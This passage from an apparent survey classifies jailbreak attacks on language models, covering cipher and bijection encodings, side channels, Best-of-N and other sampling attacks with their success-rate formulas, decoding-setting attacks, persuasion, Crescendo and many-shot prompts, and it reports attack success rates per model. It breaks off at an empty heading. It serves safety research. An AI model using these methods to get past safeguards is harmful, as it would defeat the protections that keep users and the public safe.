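In all these attacks, the language or code may have appeared in the model's training data. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* is not limited to such codes because it makes up new ones. A program randomly generates a code that replaces letters with other letters, numbers or tokens, and teaches it to the model through translated examples in the prompt. It then sends the encoded request and translates the reply back. If one code fails, the program generates another.

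Like Best-of-N, bijection learning isn't optimisation-based, because it draws each new code at random. Its designers did first choose a suitable level of difficulty for each model, though.

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bijection learning succeeded on 86.3% of the 320 requests in the HarmBench test set, with up to 20 codes per request. Eleven older encodings reached 20.9%, counting a request as a success if any of the eleven worked. Some of that gap comes from the larger number of attempts, since trying more codes more than doubled bijection learning's success rate on every model. People checked each response that an automated judge had labelled unsafe and removed the false positives.

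### Why the model has to be able to read the code

An encoded request is useless to the attacker if the model can't recover its meaning. Yuan and colleagues had people check whether replies were natural and relevant to the question. GPT-4 gave such replies 94% of the time in the Caesar cipher and 86% in Morse code. GPT-3.5 never did, so it was safe from these two ciphers only because it couldn't use them. When the program replaced each character with its standard numeric code, which GPT-3.5 could sometimes follow, the average unsafe rate across all 11 kinds of request was 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for GPT-4.

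A code can be too strong for a jailbreak, because the model has to be able to read it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* encrypted 501 ordinary texts with nine methods and asked models to recover them without any examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 98% of the Caesar texts exactly, GPT-4o 66% and the small model Mistral-7B none. No model recovered any text encrypted with AES, a modern standard. Because all the texts were harmless, the scores only show which models could read a code. The paper treats a low score as a sign of resistance to attack, but a model that can read a code might still refuse a harmful request written in it.

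Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, used the same 50 harmful requests to measure the share that the model decoded correctly and the attack success rate (ASR). Each cell in the table gives the decoding figure first and the ASR second. Base64 is a common way of writing computer data as text. In word substitution, the attacker replaces words with others and gives the model a list of the replacements.

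| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text with a priming sentence | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
| Base64 | 100% / 10% | 86% / 46% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 16% |
| ArtPrompt | 0% / 16% | 2% / 26% | 0% / 14% | 0% / 38% |
| Word substitution | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |
| Two ciphers in layers | 92% / 78% | 2% / 24% | 8% / 46% | 0% / 46% |

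Layering two ciphers nearly doubled the ASR on GPT-4o, which could still decode the result. The ASR fell on the other three models, which could almost never decode it. The Base64 row shows that decoding isn't enough for an attack to succeed. GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request but gave an unsafe reply to only 10% of them, probably because its safety training had covered such a common format.

In the ArtPrompt row, the attack sometimes succeeded on models that had decoded nothing, which seems to contradict the need for decoding. Handa and colleagues explain that a model can recover part of a sentence and guess the rest. In a separate test, they replaced the letters of ordinary sentences with random characters, and decoding got much worse. This suggests that the models relied on familiar language as well as the cipher's rule.

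Handa and colleagues also added a priming sentence to each request to nudge the model towards an unsafe reply, and this may explain some of the successes better than the cipher does. On Llama-3.1-8B, the priming sentence alone produced unsafe replies to 66% of the plain-text requests, more than most of the encodings did, so encoding made most attacks on this model less effective. GPT-4o is a better test of the cipher's effect because the priming sentence alone never worked on it.

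### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

An attacker can try more codes on a model that can read more of them. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* examined this by varying how many letters of the alphabet a code changed. The models understood and refused the requests when the code changed few letters, and weaker models produced jumbled text when it changed nearly all the letters. The attack worked best between these extremes, and stronger models could process harder codes.

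The paper suggests that a hard code overloads the model, because translating it leaves less capacity for recognising a harmful request and writing an answer at the same time. In support, it reports that scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell steadily as the codes became harder. The usual explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training didn't cover the kind of input the model received. Both explanations could be true, and the falling test scores don't show that the model became worse at recognising harm for the same reason.

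The same paper concludes, from a comparison using 35 requests, that the stronger model in a family is more vulnerable. Its larger tests only partly support this. On HarmBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ASR of the Claude models, but GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two GPT models, had an ASR of 64.1%, compared with 59.1% for GPT-4o. On a second set of 50 requests, the ASR was 88% for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for GPT-4o.

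The results of Handa and colleagues support the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o were both good at decoding word substitution, but the ASR was 88% on Llama and only 40% on GPT-4o, the larger model. When two models can decode a message about equally well, the more capable one may be safer.

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including six available only through an interface and five smaller open models. It measured how often a model gave a harmful answer to a plain request but not to the same request after an attack had rewritten it. For attacks that transform or obscure the prompt, including ArtPrompt and a multilingual attack, this happened in 24.1% of cases on the open models and 4.7% on the interface-only models. Sometimes the smaller model couldn't make sense of the rewritten request. In those cases the attack prevented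 a harmful answer the model would otherwise have given, so a low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence about the model's safety training.

Attack success rates (ASR) varied widely among the stronger models in this study. CodeChameleon, which encrypts a request and presents it as a programming task, had an ASR of 94% on GPT-4.1 and 68% on Claude Sonnet 4. On the newer GPT-5.2, most attacks that apply a fixed transformation had an ASR near zero. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be worse at reading code than GPT-4.1, so better safeguards are the more likely reason.

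Rivasseau used prompts to teach models arbitrary letter swaps. Yuan and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that ciphers absent from pre-training data couldn't work. Consistent with that, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish in Rivasseau's tests. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 learned the codes and gave harmful answers in them. GPT-5.5 also learned to converse in code, but it gave harmful answers only when Rivasseau added another known jailbreak.

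Rivasseau ran these tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the models first decoded the request into plain English, and their safety training still worked. Rivasseau presents the attack as new, but GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had already learned random codes through bijection learning in 2024. Whether older models produce gibberish may therefore depend on the code's difficulty as well as the model's age.

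These studies suggest that more capable models can read codes that weaker models can't, which attackers can exploit. Whether a model then gives a harmful answer depends on its safeguards, which have improved in some of the more capable models.

Filters that screen a model's messages have the same difficulty with codes. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* tested filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the attack had an ASR of 73.8% without a filter. A filter based on the weaker GPT-4o-mini reduced this by 9 percentage points. One based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, which could read the codes as well as the target model could, reduced it by only 10.

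### Other names for encoding attacks

Most papers that describe encoding attacks call them something other than side-channel attacks. The names overlap, but each one covers a slightly different set.

| Name | Source | What it includes | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel communication | Zeng and colleagues | Ciphers, low-resource languages, tricks based on program code | Rare kinds of input |
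| Encoding-based | *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* | Ciphers, Morse code, ASCII art, low-resource languages | Form of the prompt |
| Obfuscation and encoding | Hong and colleagues | Altered characters, ciphers, translation, program code and markup | Form of the prompt |
| Covert | Rivasseau | Ciphers, ASCII art, requests made by implication | How the prompt conveys its meaning |
| Flaw-based | Xu and colleagues | Poor handling of some languages, gaps in pre-training data, miscalibration | Weakness exploited |
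| Prompt-based | Handa and colleagues | Ciphers, ASCII art, low-resource languages, program code | No optimisation |

"Encoding-based" is the clearest of these names because anyone can tell whether it applies by looking at the prompt. "Covert" is broader because it also covers requests implied in plain English. "Flaw-based", the term used in Xu and colleagues' 2026 *SoK*, is broader still and depends on a theory of why an attack works. It would also cover a plain-English prompt that exploited a quirk of one model.

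Attacks that use low-resource languages are difficult to place even within a single scheme. Hong and colleagues include translation under obfuscation and encoding, but they also mention low-resource languages under attacks on the blind spots of defences. Their taxonomy allows several labels per attack, so the same attack can have one label for what the attacker does to the text and another for why it might get past the defences.

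### Leaked signals

In the leaked-signal sense, the attacker learns from information the system unintentionally discloses. Verma and colleagues describe side channels that arise from common practices in building models, such as removing duplicate documents from training data. If the presence of one document means the filter must have removed another, an outsider may be able to tell whether a particular document was in the data.

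That is a breach of privacy, not a jailbreak, because the attacker isn't trying to get an answer to a harmful request. The same is true of another example from Verma and colleagues, in which an outsider recovers the weights of a model's last layer by studying its outputs. Most of the side channels they list have similar aims.

In a jailbreak, an attacker can use a leak as a feedback signal. For example, the interface setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely also lets customers work out hidden token probabilities. The more a customer has to boost a token before it appears, the less likely it was to begin with. An attacker could use this to estimate GCG's objective, the probability of a compliant opening, without seeing the model's weights.

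A fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of a model on a customer's own examples, could provide a similar signal. It may report the model's loss on those examples so the customer can tell whether training is going well. If the loss also shows how likely the model is to give a particular reply to a particular prompt, an attacker could use it to compare prompts.

Token probabilities are a side channel only if the provider didn't mean to disclose them. Some interfaces return them on request and describe them in the documentation. An attacker who uses those probabilities has grey-box access, but is reading an ordinary output, like the text of a reply, rather than leaked information.

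Under this strict definition, the same attack using the same numbers can be a side-channel attack on one interface but not on another, and its classification can change when a provider rewrites its documentation. The access criterion avoids this problem. Hong and colleagues count log-probabilities as grey-box access whether or not the provider meant to reveal them. Xu and colleagues have a category of "logprobe-based" attacks, which use any exposed diagnostic signal, including log outputs, auxiliary classifier scores and, with white-box access, gradients.

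Even Verma and colleagues don't apply the strict definition throughout. They discuss inferred token probabilities under "inversion attacks", which try to recover hidden data, prompts or weights. Their side-channel attacks include a jailbreak that exploits knowledge of a model's decoding settings, which control how software picks each token. These settings are often documented controls, and changing them doesn't require a leak, so the jailbreak fits better among attacks that alter decoding and leave the prompt unchanged.

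### What the two senses mean for classification

A reader can usually tell from the finished prompt whether a jailbreak is "side-channel" in the encoding sense, because that sense concerns the prompt's form. The leaked-signal sense depends on the feedback the attacker received, which the prompt doesn't reveal.

A leaked-signal attack is usually optimisation-based too, because a probability or a loss doesn't get past a refusal by itself. The attacker has to use it to guide a search for a prompt that does. But if a system leaked its hidden instructions, for instance, a person could read them and write a single prompt by hand, without a search.

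Encoding attacks such as CipherChat don't need a search, but a program can search for a good encoding, as EvoJail does. Chen and colleagues built MetaCipher, a multi-agent framework for cipher attacks. An attack could fit both senses of "side-channel" by using leaked probabilities to choose between ciphers.

The label is uncommon in either sense. Zeng and colleagues used it for encoding in 2024. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* did the same in 2025, and its description of long-tailed distributions closely resembles theirs. Verma and colleagues used the label for leaks. The 2026 classifications by Xu and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Rivasseau have no "side-channel" category. In a paper on jailbreaks, the label is somewhat more likely to mean encoding, but a reader from computer security will expect it to mean a leak. The terms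 "encoding attack" and "leaked-signal attack" avoid this confusion.

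## What does "distribution-based" mean for a jailbreak?

A probability distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome. Three distributions matter in a jailbreak: the inputs used to train the model, the prompts the attacker might send, and the replies the model might generate. Researchers have named attacks after each.

The three senses classify attacks by different criteria: the weakness exploited, the way prompts are produced, and the part of the system altered. Long-tail attacks exploit the model's poor preparation for rare inputs. In sampling attacks, the attacker produces prompts by drawing many at random. In decoding attacks, the attacker alters how software samples the model's reply.

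### Inputs that were rare in training

The long tail of a distribution consists of the many kinds of item that each appear rarely. *Evolving Jailbreaks*, the 2026 paper that presents EvoJail, defines long-tail attacks as inputs that are far from the training distribution and often unreadable to people, but whose meaning the model can still recover. The definition covers rare languages, ciphers, requests disguised as program code, reordered text, altered symbols and tricks with how text is split into tokens.

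The paper also states the idea formally for encoded requests, using an encryption function E and a decryption function D that must meet three conditions. The encrypted request must look harmless or meaningless, decryption must restore the original request q exactly (D(E(q)) = q), and the finished prompt must lie in the long tail of the training distribution.

EvoJail never measures that last condition, the only one about a distribution. Its search scores candidate prompts on their attack success rate (ASR) and on the perplexity of the model's reply (lower for more fluent text), but not on their rarity. Outsiders would struggle to measure rarity because they can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so in practice "long-tail" is a judgement about what the data probably contained.

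EvoJail doesn't strictly enforce exact decryption either. A language model tries to repair function pairs that fail the check, but the program keeps any pair that is still faulty when the attempts run out. The example printed in the paper is faulty because its encryption reverses the first group of words and its decryption leaves that group reversed. A model could still guess the meaning, as Handa and colleagues found with ASCII art.

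The long tail that helps an attacker is made up of inputs that were rare in safety training specifically, because a model couldn't read an input that was rare in every stage of training. An encoding can therefore leave the long tail when developers add it to their safety data, as may have happened with Base64.

Most encodings are long-tail inputs, so this sense overlaps heavily with the encoding sense of "side-channel". *AutoJailbreak* combines the two names into "long-tail encoding attacks". But some attacks are long-tail without being encodings, because "long-tail" describes why a prompt might work rather than its form. Liao and Sun (2024) say in *AmpleGCG* that GCG targets "long-tail gibberish cases" that rarely occur in real use. A GCG suffix encodes nothing, and the request beside it stays in plain language. Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*,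 also apply the label to rare phrasing and manipulative edge cases, which need not be encoded or unreadable.

### Prompts drawn from a distribution

In the formal definition of a jailbreak, a transformation T turns a harmful request into a prompt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat the prompt as a random draw instead:

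P_j ∼ π(· | P_harm)

Here π is the attacker's distribution over prompts for that request. A single draw may be very unlikely to work, but the attacker can draw many times.

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, show how this changes the attacker's problem. GCG looks for one suffix q that gives a low loss J(x, q) on a request x. The distributional version looks for a whole distribution ρ over suffixes that maximises

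E_{q∼ρ}[−J(x, q)] − β · KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀)

The first term rewards suffixes with a low loss. In the second, ρ₀ is an ordinary language model's distribution over text, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far ρ has moved away from it. The number β sets the penalty for moving, which keeps the suffixes readable. The best solution is

ρ*(q | x) ∝ ρ₀(q | x) · exp(−J(x, q)/β)

The ideal attacker would write like an ordinary language model but favour suffixes with a low loss. Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical, so real attacks use one that is easier to obtain. They differ mainly in where they get it.

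AmpleGCG learns its distribution from suffixes that GCG found and discarded. GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss, but Liao and Sun noticed that this suffix can fail while others with a higher loss succeed. The loss covers every token of a compliant opening, so it can be low overall even when the loss on the first token is high. The model then starts with a refusal and keeps refusing. When Liao and Sun tried every candidate from GCG's searches on 30 requests, the ASR on Llama-2-7B rose from 20% to 77%. They found an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes for each request they broke.

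Liao and Sun then trained a language model on working suffixes for 318 requests, so that it could write suffixes for new ones. The training set had 200 suffixes for each request, according to the follow-up paper *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024). On 100 new requests, AmpleGCG reached an ASR of 99% against Llama-2-7B with 200 suffixes per request, while GCG reached 1% when run separately on each. That gap is misleading, because Liao and Sun took 56 of the test requests from those on which GCG had already failed even with all its candidate suffixes. A fairer comparison is with a set of 257 suffixes that GCG had optimised for many requests at once, which reached 94%, while AmpleGCG reached 99% with the same number.

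*AdvPrompter* (2024) also trains a language model to write suffixes, but it alternates between search and training. According to Beetham and colleagues, it repeatedly searches for a good suffix for each training request, then trains the generator on the results. The trained generator writes a suffix in one or two seconds, compared with at least 20 minutes for GCG, and its suffixes read more naturally.

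In Best-of-N, people define the distribution by choosing a few kinds of random edit. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used scrambled letters, random capitals and small character changes for text, and similar edits for images and speech. In tests with 159 requests and up to 10,000 tries for each, the attack had an ASR of 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% on GPT-4o. Asking Claude once in plain text worked for 0.6% of requests. People reviewed every reply that the automated judge flagged.

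LIAR, the attack that Beetham and colleagues propose, takes its distribution from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019. GPT-2 simply continues the harmful request, and the program sends each continuation to the target. Nobody trains GPT-2 for the purpose. Beetham and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall from the best possible attacker is at most

KL(ρ_best ‖ ρ₀) / (N − 1)

after N samples. If the divergence were 10, the limit on the shortfall would be 1.1 after 10 samples and 0.1 after 101. These are units of the attacker's reward and can't be read as success rates. The guarantee is also weak if GPT-2 would almost never write the suffixes that work, since the divergence is then very large.

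| Attack | Source of the distribution | Training needed | Usual form of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | Working suffixes from GCG's searches | Yes, once the searches end | Request plus gibberish |
| AdvPrompter | Suffixes from a search that alternates with training | Yes | Request plus readable text |
| Best-of-N | Random edits that people chose | No | Scrambled version of the request |
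| LIAR | GPT-2's ordinary continuations | No | Request plus readable text |

Training helps most when the attacker has few tries. Averaged over six target models, Beetham and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 46% for AdvPrompter and 33% for LIAR with one suffix per request. With 100 suffixes, the rates were 87% and 79%. AdvPrompter needed 22 hours of preparation, while LIAR needed 37 seconds.

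For Best-of-N, the distribution matters more than any single prompt drawn from it. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful text prompts to the same models, they worked only about 30% of the time. They also found no significant link between the kind of edit and the content of the request. They attribute the attack's success to the variety of the prompts rather than to any particular edit. Sampling therefore describes this attack better than the long tail does, though scrambled text may also be rare in safety training.

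### How success grows with the number of tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01 and N = 100, the chance that at least one prompt works is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 500 tries it is over 99%. A program that can keep drawing prompts will therefore almost certainly get an answer, even if each prompt fails 99 times in 100.

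Average success over a set of requests rises more slowly, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that half the requests have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001. After 100 tries, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded but only 9.5% of the hard ones, for an average of about 55%. If every request had the average probability, 0.0505, the success rate would be over 99%. After 1,000 tries, the average for the mixed set is still only 82%, because nearly all the easy requests had already succeeded by the hundredth try and only the hard ones could raise it further.

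Real requests do differ in this way. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries each needed and found that the same requests tended to be hard for different models, with correlations between the models' rankings mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

Across many models, they found that the ASR roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the type of input. Under this law, multiplying the number of tries by ten always multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. If b were 0.3, the factor would be about one half, so an ASR of 50% would rise to 71% with ten times as many tries and to 84% with a hundred times as many.

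Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the curve by reanalysing the Best-of-N data. They found that, for each individual request, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with N, as the formula for independent tries predicts. The average across requests follows a power law only when enough requests have a success probability p close to zero. More exactly, the density of requests near p = 0 has to behave like p^(b−1), with the same b as in the power law. As N grows, the easier requests succeed, so the remaining failure rate depends on how many very hard requests there are.

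The results for Llama 3 8B support this account. Its attack success rate rose faster than a power law, and Best-of-N jailbroke it on every request within the allowed tries. There was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to 1,000 tries and used it to forecast the ASR on text models at 10,000 tries. The average error was 4.4 percentage points, though the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASR. Feng and colleagues directly modelled how success probabilities vary across requests, using a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

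Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a true power law. In his model, the exponent b rises slowly as N grows, which would explain why forecasts from small samples can be too low. He also suggests that the faster, exponential growth reported at large N comes from the limited size of the benchmarks, because any finite list of requests has a hardest one. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most experiments he added noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt instead of editing its text. It is safest to treat the power law as an approximation over the range that researchers have tested.

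Because the curves have different slopes, which attack looks stronger can depend on the number of tries, N, so an ASR for a sampling attack means little without it. Feng and colleagues compared the random edits of Best-of-N with another attack, ADV-LLM, on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR with one try, but Best-of-N had the higher ASR with 15.

### Replies drawn from an altered distribution

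Each Best-of-N attempt involves two random draws. The attacker's program draws a prompt, and then the software that runs the model draws a reply. A decoding attack leaves the request unchanged and alters how the reply is drawn.

The simplest way is to change the decoding settings. One setting, the temperature, makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. At temperature τ, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a reply can begin with only two tokens. One has a probability of 95% and leads to a refusal, and the other has a probability of 5% and leads to an answer. The probability of the token that leads to an answer rises to 19% at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.3% at 0.5.

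*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* describes work by Huang and colleagues (2023), who called this approach generation exploitation and found that small changes to settings such as temperature could break a model's safety training. The survey also covers a more direct method by Zhang and colleagues, which forces the model to generate particular tokens, changing the probabilities of everything that follows.

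Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which the survey credits to Zhao and colleagues, uses a small model as a reference for changing the token probabilities of a large one. Unlike a fine-tuning attack, it leaves the large model's weights unchanged, but the model's replies come from a different distribution. It requires more access than Best-of-N, because an attacker can't adjust token probabilities through a chat window.

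*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) offers a theory of why attacks on the output distribution could work. It divides a prompt into a concept, such as making a bomb, and a query, which is the way of asking about it. For each prompt, the model has a distribution over possible explanations, some harmful and some safe. Safety training should concentrate that distribution on the safe ones, but according to the theory it does so only partly, and the harmful explanations from pre-training remain available with low probability.

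From this they prove that, under their assumptions, some change to the query can always jailbreak the model. The proof covers attacks on the prompt, with the decoding settings held fixed. It also assumes that a model can still produce harmful explanations after safety training. The main evidence cited for this assumption is that changing the decoding settings can make a model give such explanations in response to direct requests. Since the success of decoding attacks is used to support the theory, the theory can't serve as independent evidence for why those attacks work.

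More randomness doesn't always help the attacker. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B at various temperatures, repeating each request 1,000 times. The ASR peaked at about 65% near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above that, as the replies became incoherent. At low temperatures, the replies more often followed fixed patterns of refusal.

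Best-of-N also works without randomness in the reply, because its prompts vary enough. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so that the software picked the most likely token each time, the attack's ASR on text models fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points.

### Is sampling different from optimisation?

Long-tail attacks are defined by the weakness they exploit and decoding attacks by what the attacker alters, so both are easy to tell apart from optimisation-based attacks. An attack in either group can also use a search, as EvoJail does. Sampling attacks are harder to separate from optimisation-based attacks because both are ways of finding a prompt.

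Best-of-N and LIAR don't count as optimisation-based attacks because neither has a rule for using results to choose the next candidate. LIAR can pick the best of N samples, but it draws every sample from the same distribution. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced Best-of-N, say that it "does not require optimization".

AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter optimise in advance. Both use measured results to find suffixes and train a generator, which meets the test. The trained generator can then produce suffixes for a new request without learning from the target's replies. *GASP* (2024) calls AdvPrompter an "optimization framework" and says it adapts poorly to individual targets. *GASP*'s own generator keeps training on live feedback from the target, which makes it closer to ordinary optimisation.

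Beyer and colleagues argue that sampling and optimisation are two ends of one scale. They describe an attack as a series of T steps, with n_t replies sampled at step t. GCG samples one reply, at the last step, so its schedule (n_1, …, n_T) is (0, …, 0, 1). Best-of-N samples one reply at every step, which gives (1, …, 1), and its steps don't build on each other. An attacker with a fixed budget can divide it between improving the prompt and sampling more replies.

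Their experiments also suggest that sampling accounts for much of the success of some optimisation-based attacks. They ran five such attacks on four open models and compared the prompts from each stage with the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. This is partly because AutoDAN starts from human-written templates that already worked well on two of the models. But an attack that tests many prompts without improving them behaves much like Best-of-N, even if its designers call it optimisation. Drawing more replies during these attacks raised their ASR by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation.

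The main argument against a separate family is that the label could apply to almost any attack. Any attack that uses randomness defines a distribution over prompts, including GCG started from random suffixes and PAIR with its attacker model. Feng and colleagues apply their formula to various kinds of attack, counting each complete run as one try. Training a generator is also optimisation, and *AutoJailbreak* lists AmpleGCG alongside GCG among gradient-based attacks.

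The case for a separate family is that independent draws behave predictably. Forecasts of large-scale success depend on the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, which applies only if one try doesn't influence the next. Biroli therefore excludes GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from his model. Defenders also face a different problem. Liao and Sun point out that a single suffix is easy to fix, but a developer who blocks one prompt from a generator still has to deal with all the others it can write.

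The arguments support a narrow family of attacks that draw their prompts independently from a distribution that stays fixed during the attack. "Sampling-based" is a clearer name for this family than "distribution-based", which also covers long-tail and decoding attacks. Best-of-N, LIAR and bijection learning, which draws a new random code after each failure, fully belong to it. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter belong to it during use and to the optimisation-based family during training. PAIR does not belong, because its attacker model receives the earlier failures before writing the next prompt.

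## Which automated attacks belong to none of these three families?

Many automated attacks belong to none of the three families because they use prompts in ordinary language, made without search, code or random draws. Zeng and colleagues named the families in 2024 partly to distinguish their own attack, which persuades the model, from all three. Other attacks fall outside the families because they spread a request over a conversation, fill a long prompt with examples, or change the model or its reply instead of the prompt.

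### Persuasion and role-play

A persuasive adversarial prompt gives the model a reason to answer, for example by citing an expert or appealing to sympathy. Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields and grouped them into 13 strategies. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples, each containing a plain harmful request, the name of a technique and a persuasive version of the request. The resulting paraphraser uses a given technique to turn a new request into a persuasive prompt.

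In its basic form, this attack belongs to none of the three families. The program works through the techniques without using any result to choose the next prompt, so it isn't optimising. The prompts rely on rhetoric in ordinary language, so they aren't encoded. There is also no sampling, because the paraphraser always picks the most likely token and so produces the same prompt for the same request and technique.

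The attack's best-known result comes from a second version that is closer to optimisation. Zeng and colleagues retrained the paraphraser on prompts that had already worked, then tried several techniques on each request. This version had an attack success rate (ASR) of over 92% on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within ten tries. AmpleGCG also learns to write suffixes by training on successful prompts, although Zeng and colleagues say their attack needed no specialised optimisation. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) adds a full feedback loop, in which the program scores each persuasive prompt and uses the score to refine the next, so it uses optimisation to find prompts that work by persuasion.

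Role-play is hard to separate from persuasion. A role-play prompt gives the model a character to play or sets the request in a story. Zeng and colleagues argue that such prompts treat the model as a follower of instructions, while persuasion treats it as a communicator that others can influence. Other researchers group the two differently. Xu and colleagues put persuasive prompts and DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, in one "strategy-based" group. *Guarding the Guardrails* gives persuasion a family of its own, with six subcategories. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a "setting" family for prompts that assign an identity or principles to the user or the model.

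Pan and colleagues combined 100 prompt templates with 50 harmful requests, tested them on seven models and labelled the prompts for 37 features. They identified giving the model an idealised character and dividing the task into more steps as direct causes of jailbreaks across all their attack families, including encryption. If that is right, role-play contributes to some attacks that other taxonomies would classify by their cipher. But 100 templates is a small sample for separating the effects of 37 features, and most of the models date from 2023.

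*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides better evidence that persuasion deserves its own family. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. In the persuasion attack, a language model rewrote each request once, without feedback. The search attack was TAP. A third group of attacks applied fixed transformations, including ciphers and a stock role-play prompt. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful.

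| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, only where the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all requests | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, only where the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker model. When they replied at all, TAP broke them about equally often, but persuasion worked more than four times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. A model's resistance to search is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to persuasion, which suggests that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less reliable because Franco tested it with a newer attacker model, which may have written more persuasive prompts.

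Models may also differ in which principles of persuasion work on them. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that each model it tested had its own pattern of susceptibility.

### Conversations and long prompts

A multi-turn attack spreads a request over several messages. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced, opens with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. If x_k is the attacker's message at turn k and y_k is the reply, the model draws that reply from

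p(y_k | x_1, y_1, …, x_{k−1}, y_{k−1}, x_k)

The model's input includes its own earlier replies, so the last message may only ask for more detail about something the model has already written, and would look harmless on its own. With PAIR, by contrast, the model's input does not build up from one attempt to the next.

Multi-turn attacks don't quite fit the formal definition of a jailbreak, which assumes a single prompt, P_j. The attacker can't write the whole conversation in advance, because each message depends on the model's previous reply. The definition still works if P_j stands for the full transcript.

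Crescendo responds to the target's replies, but it is not an optimisation-based attack because it uses each reply to continue a conversation and needs no score for comparing attempts. An automated version that scored the replies and went back to the most promising point would also be optimisation-based. Xu and colleagues avoid this overlap by putting Crescendo and similar attacks in their "multi-round" category.

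A many-shot prompt is a single message containing a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. The model tends to continue the pattern. The attacker writes all of the context, whereas Crescendo also uses the target's replies as context, so a benchmark limited to single prompts can include many-shot attacks but not Crescendo.

Zeng and colleagues would call many-shot prompts distribution-based, because they use that label for attacks that learn from successful templates, such as GPTFuzzer, and attacks that put examples in the prompt. Many-shot prompts don't fit the label when it refers to sampling or decoding attacks, since the attacker doesn't need to draw prompts at random or change how the software picks tokens. Very long invented dialogues may be rare in safety training, which would make them long-tail inputs, but that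 term covers many unusual prompts and leaves out the role of the examples.

SelfCipher, the CipherChat variant that encodes nothing, is closer to this group than to the encoding attacks because its prompt also contains harmful examples in plain language.

*AutoRISE* (2026) gives weak evidence that many-shot prompts and ciphers exploit different weaknesses. It describes an AI agent that invents, tests and revises attack strategies. OpenAI's o4-mini recognised cipher prompts as attacks but answered many-shot prompts that looked like a harmless text to continue. The agent first succeeded against GPT-5.4 with a cipher, after about 100 rounds of revision. However, that was one success in 19 attempts, and the explanation for why the models differed comes from the agent's own notes.

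### Reasoning models that plan the attack

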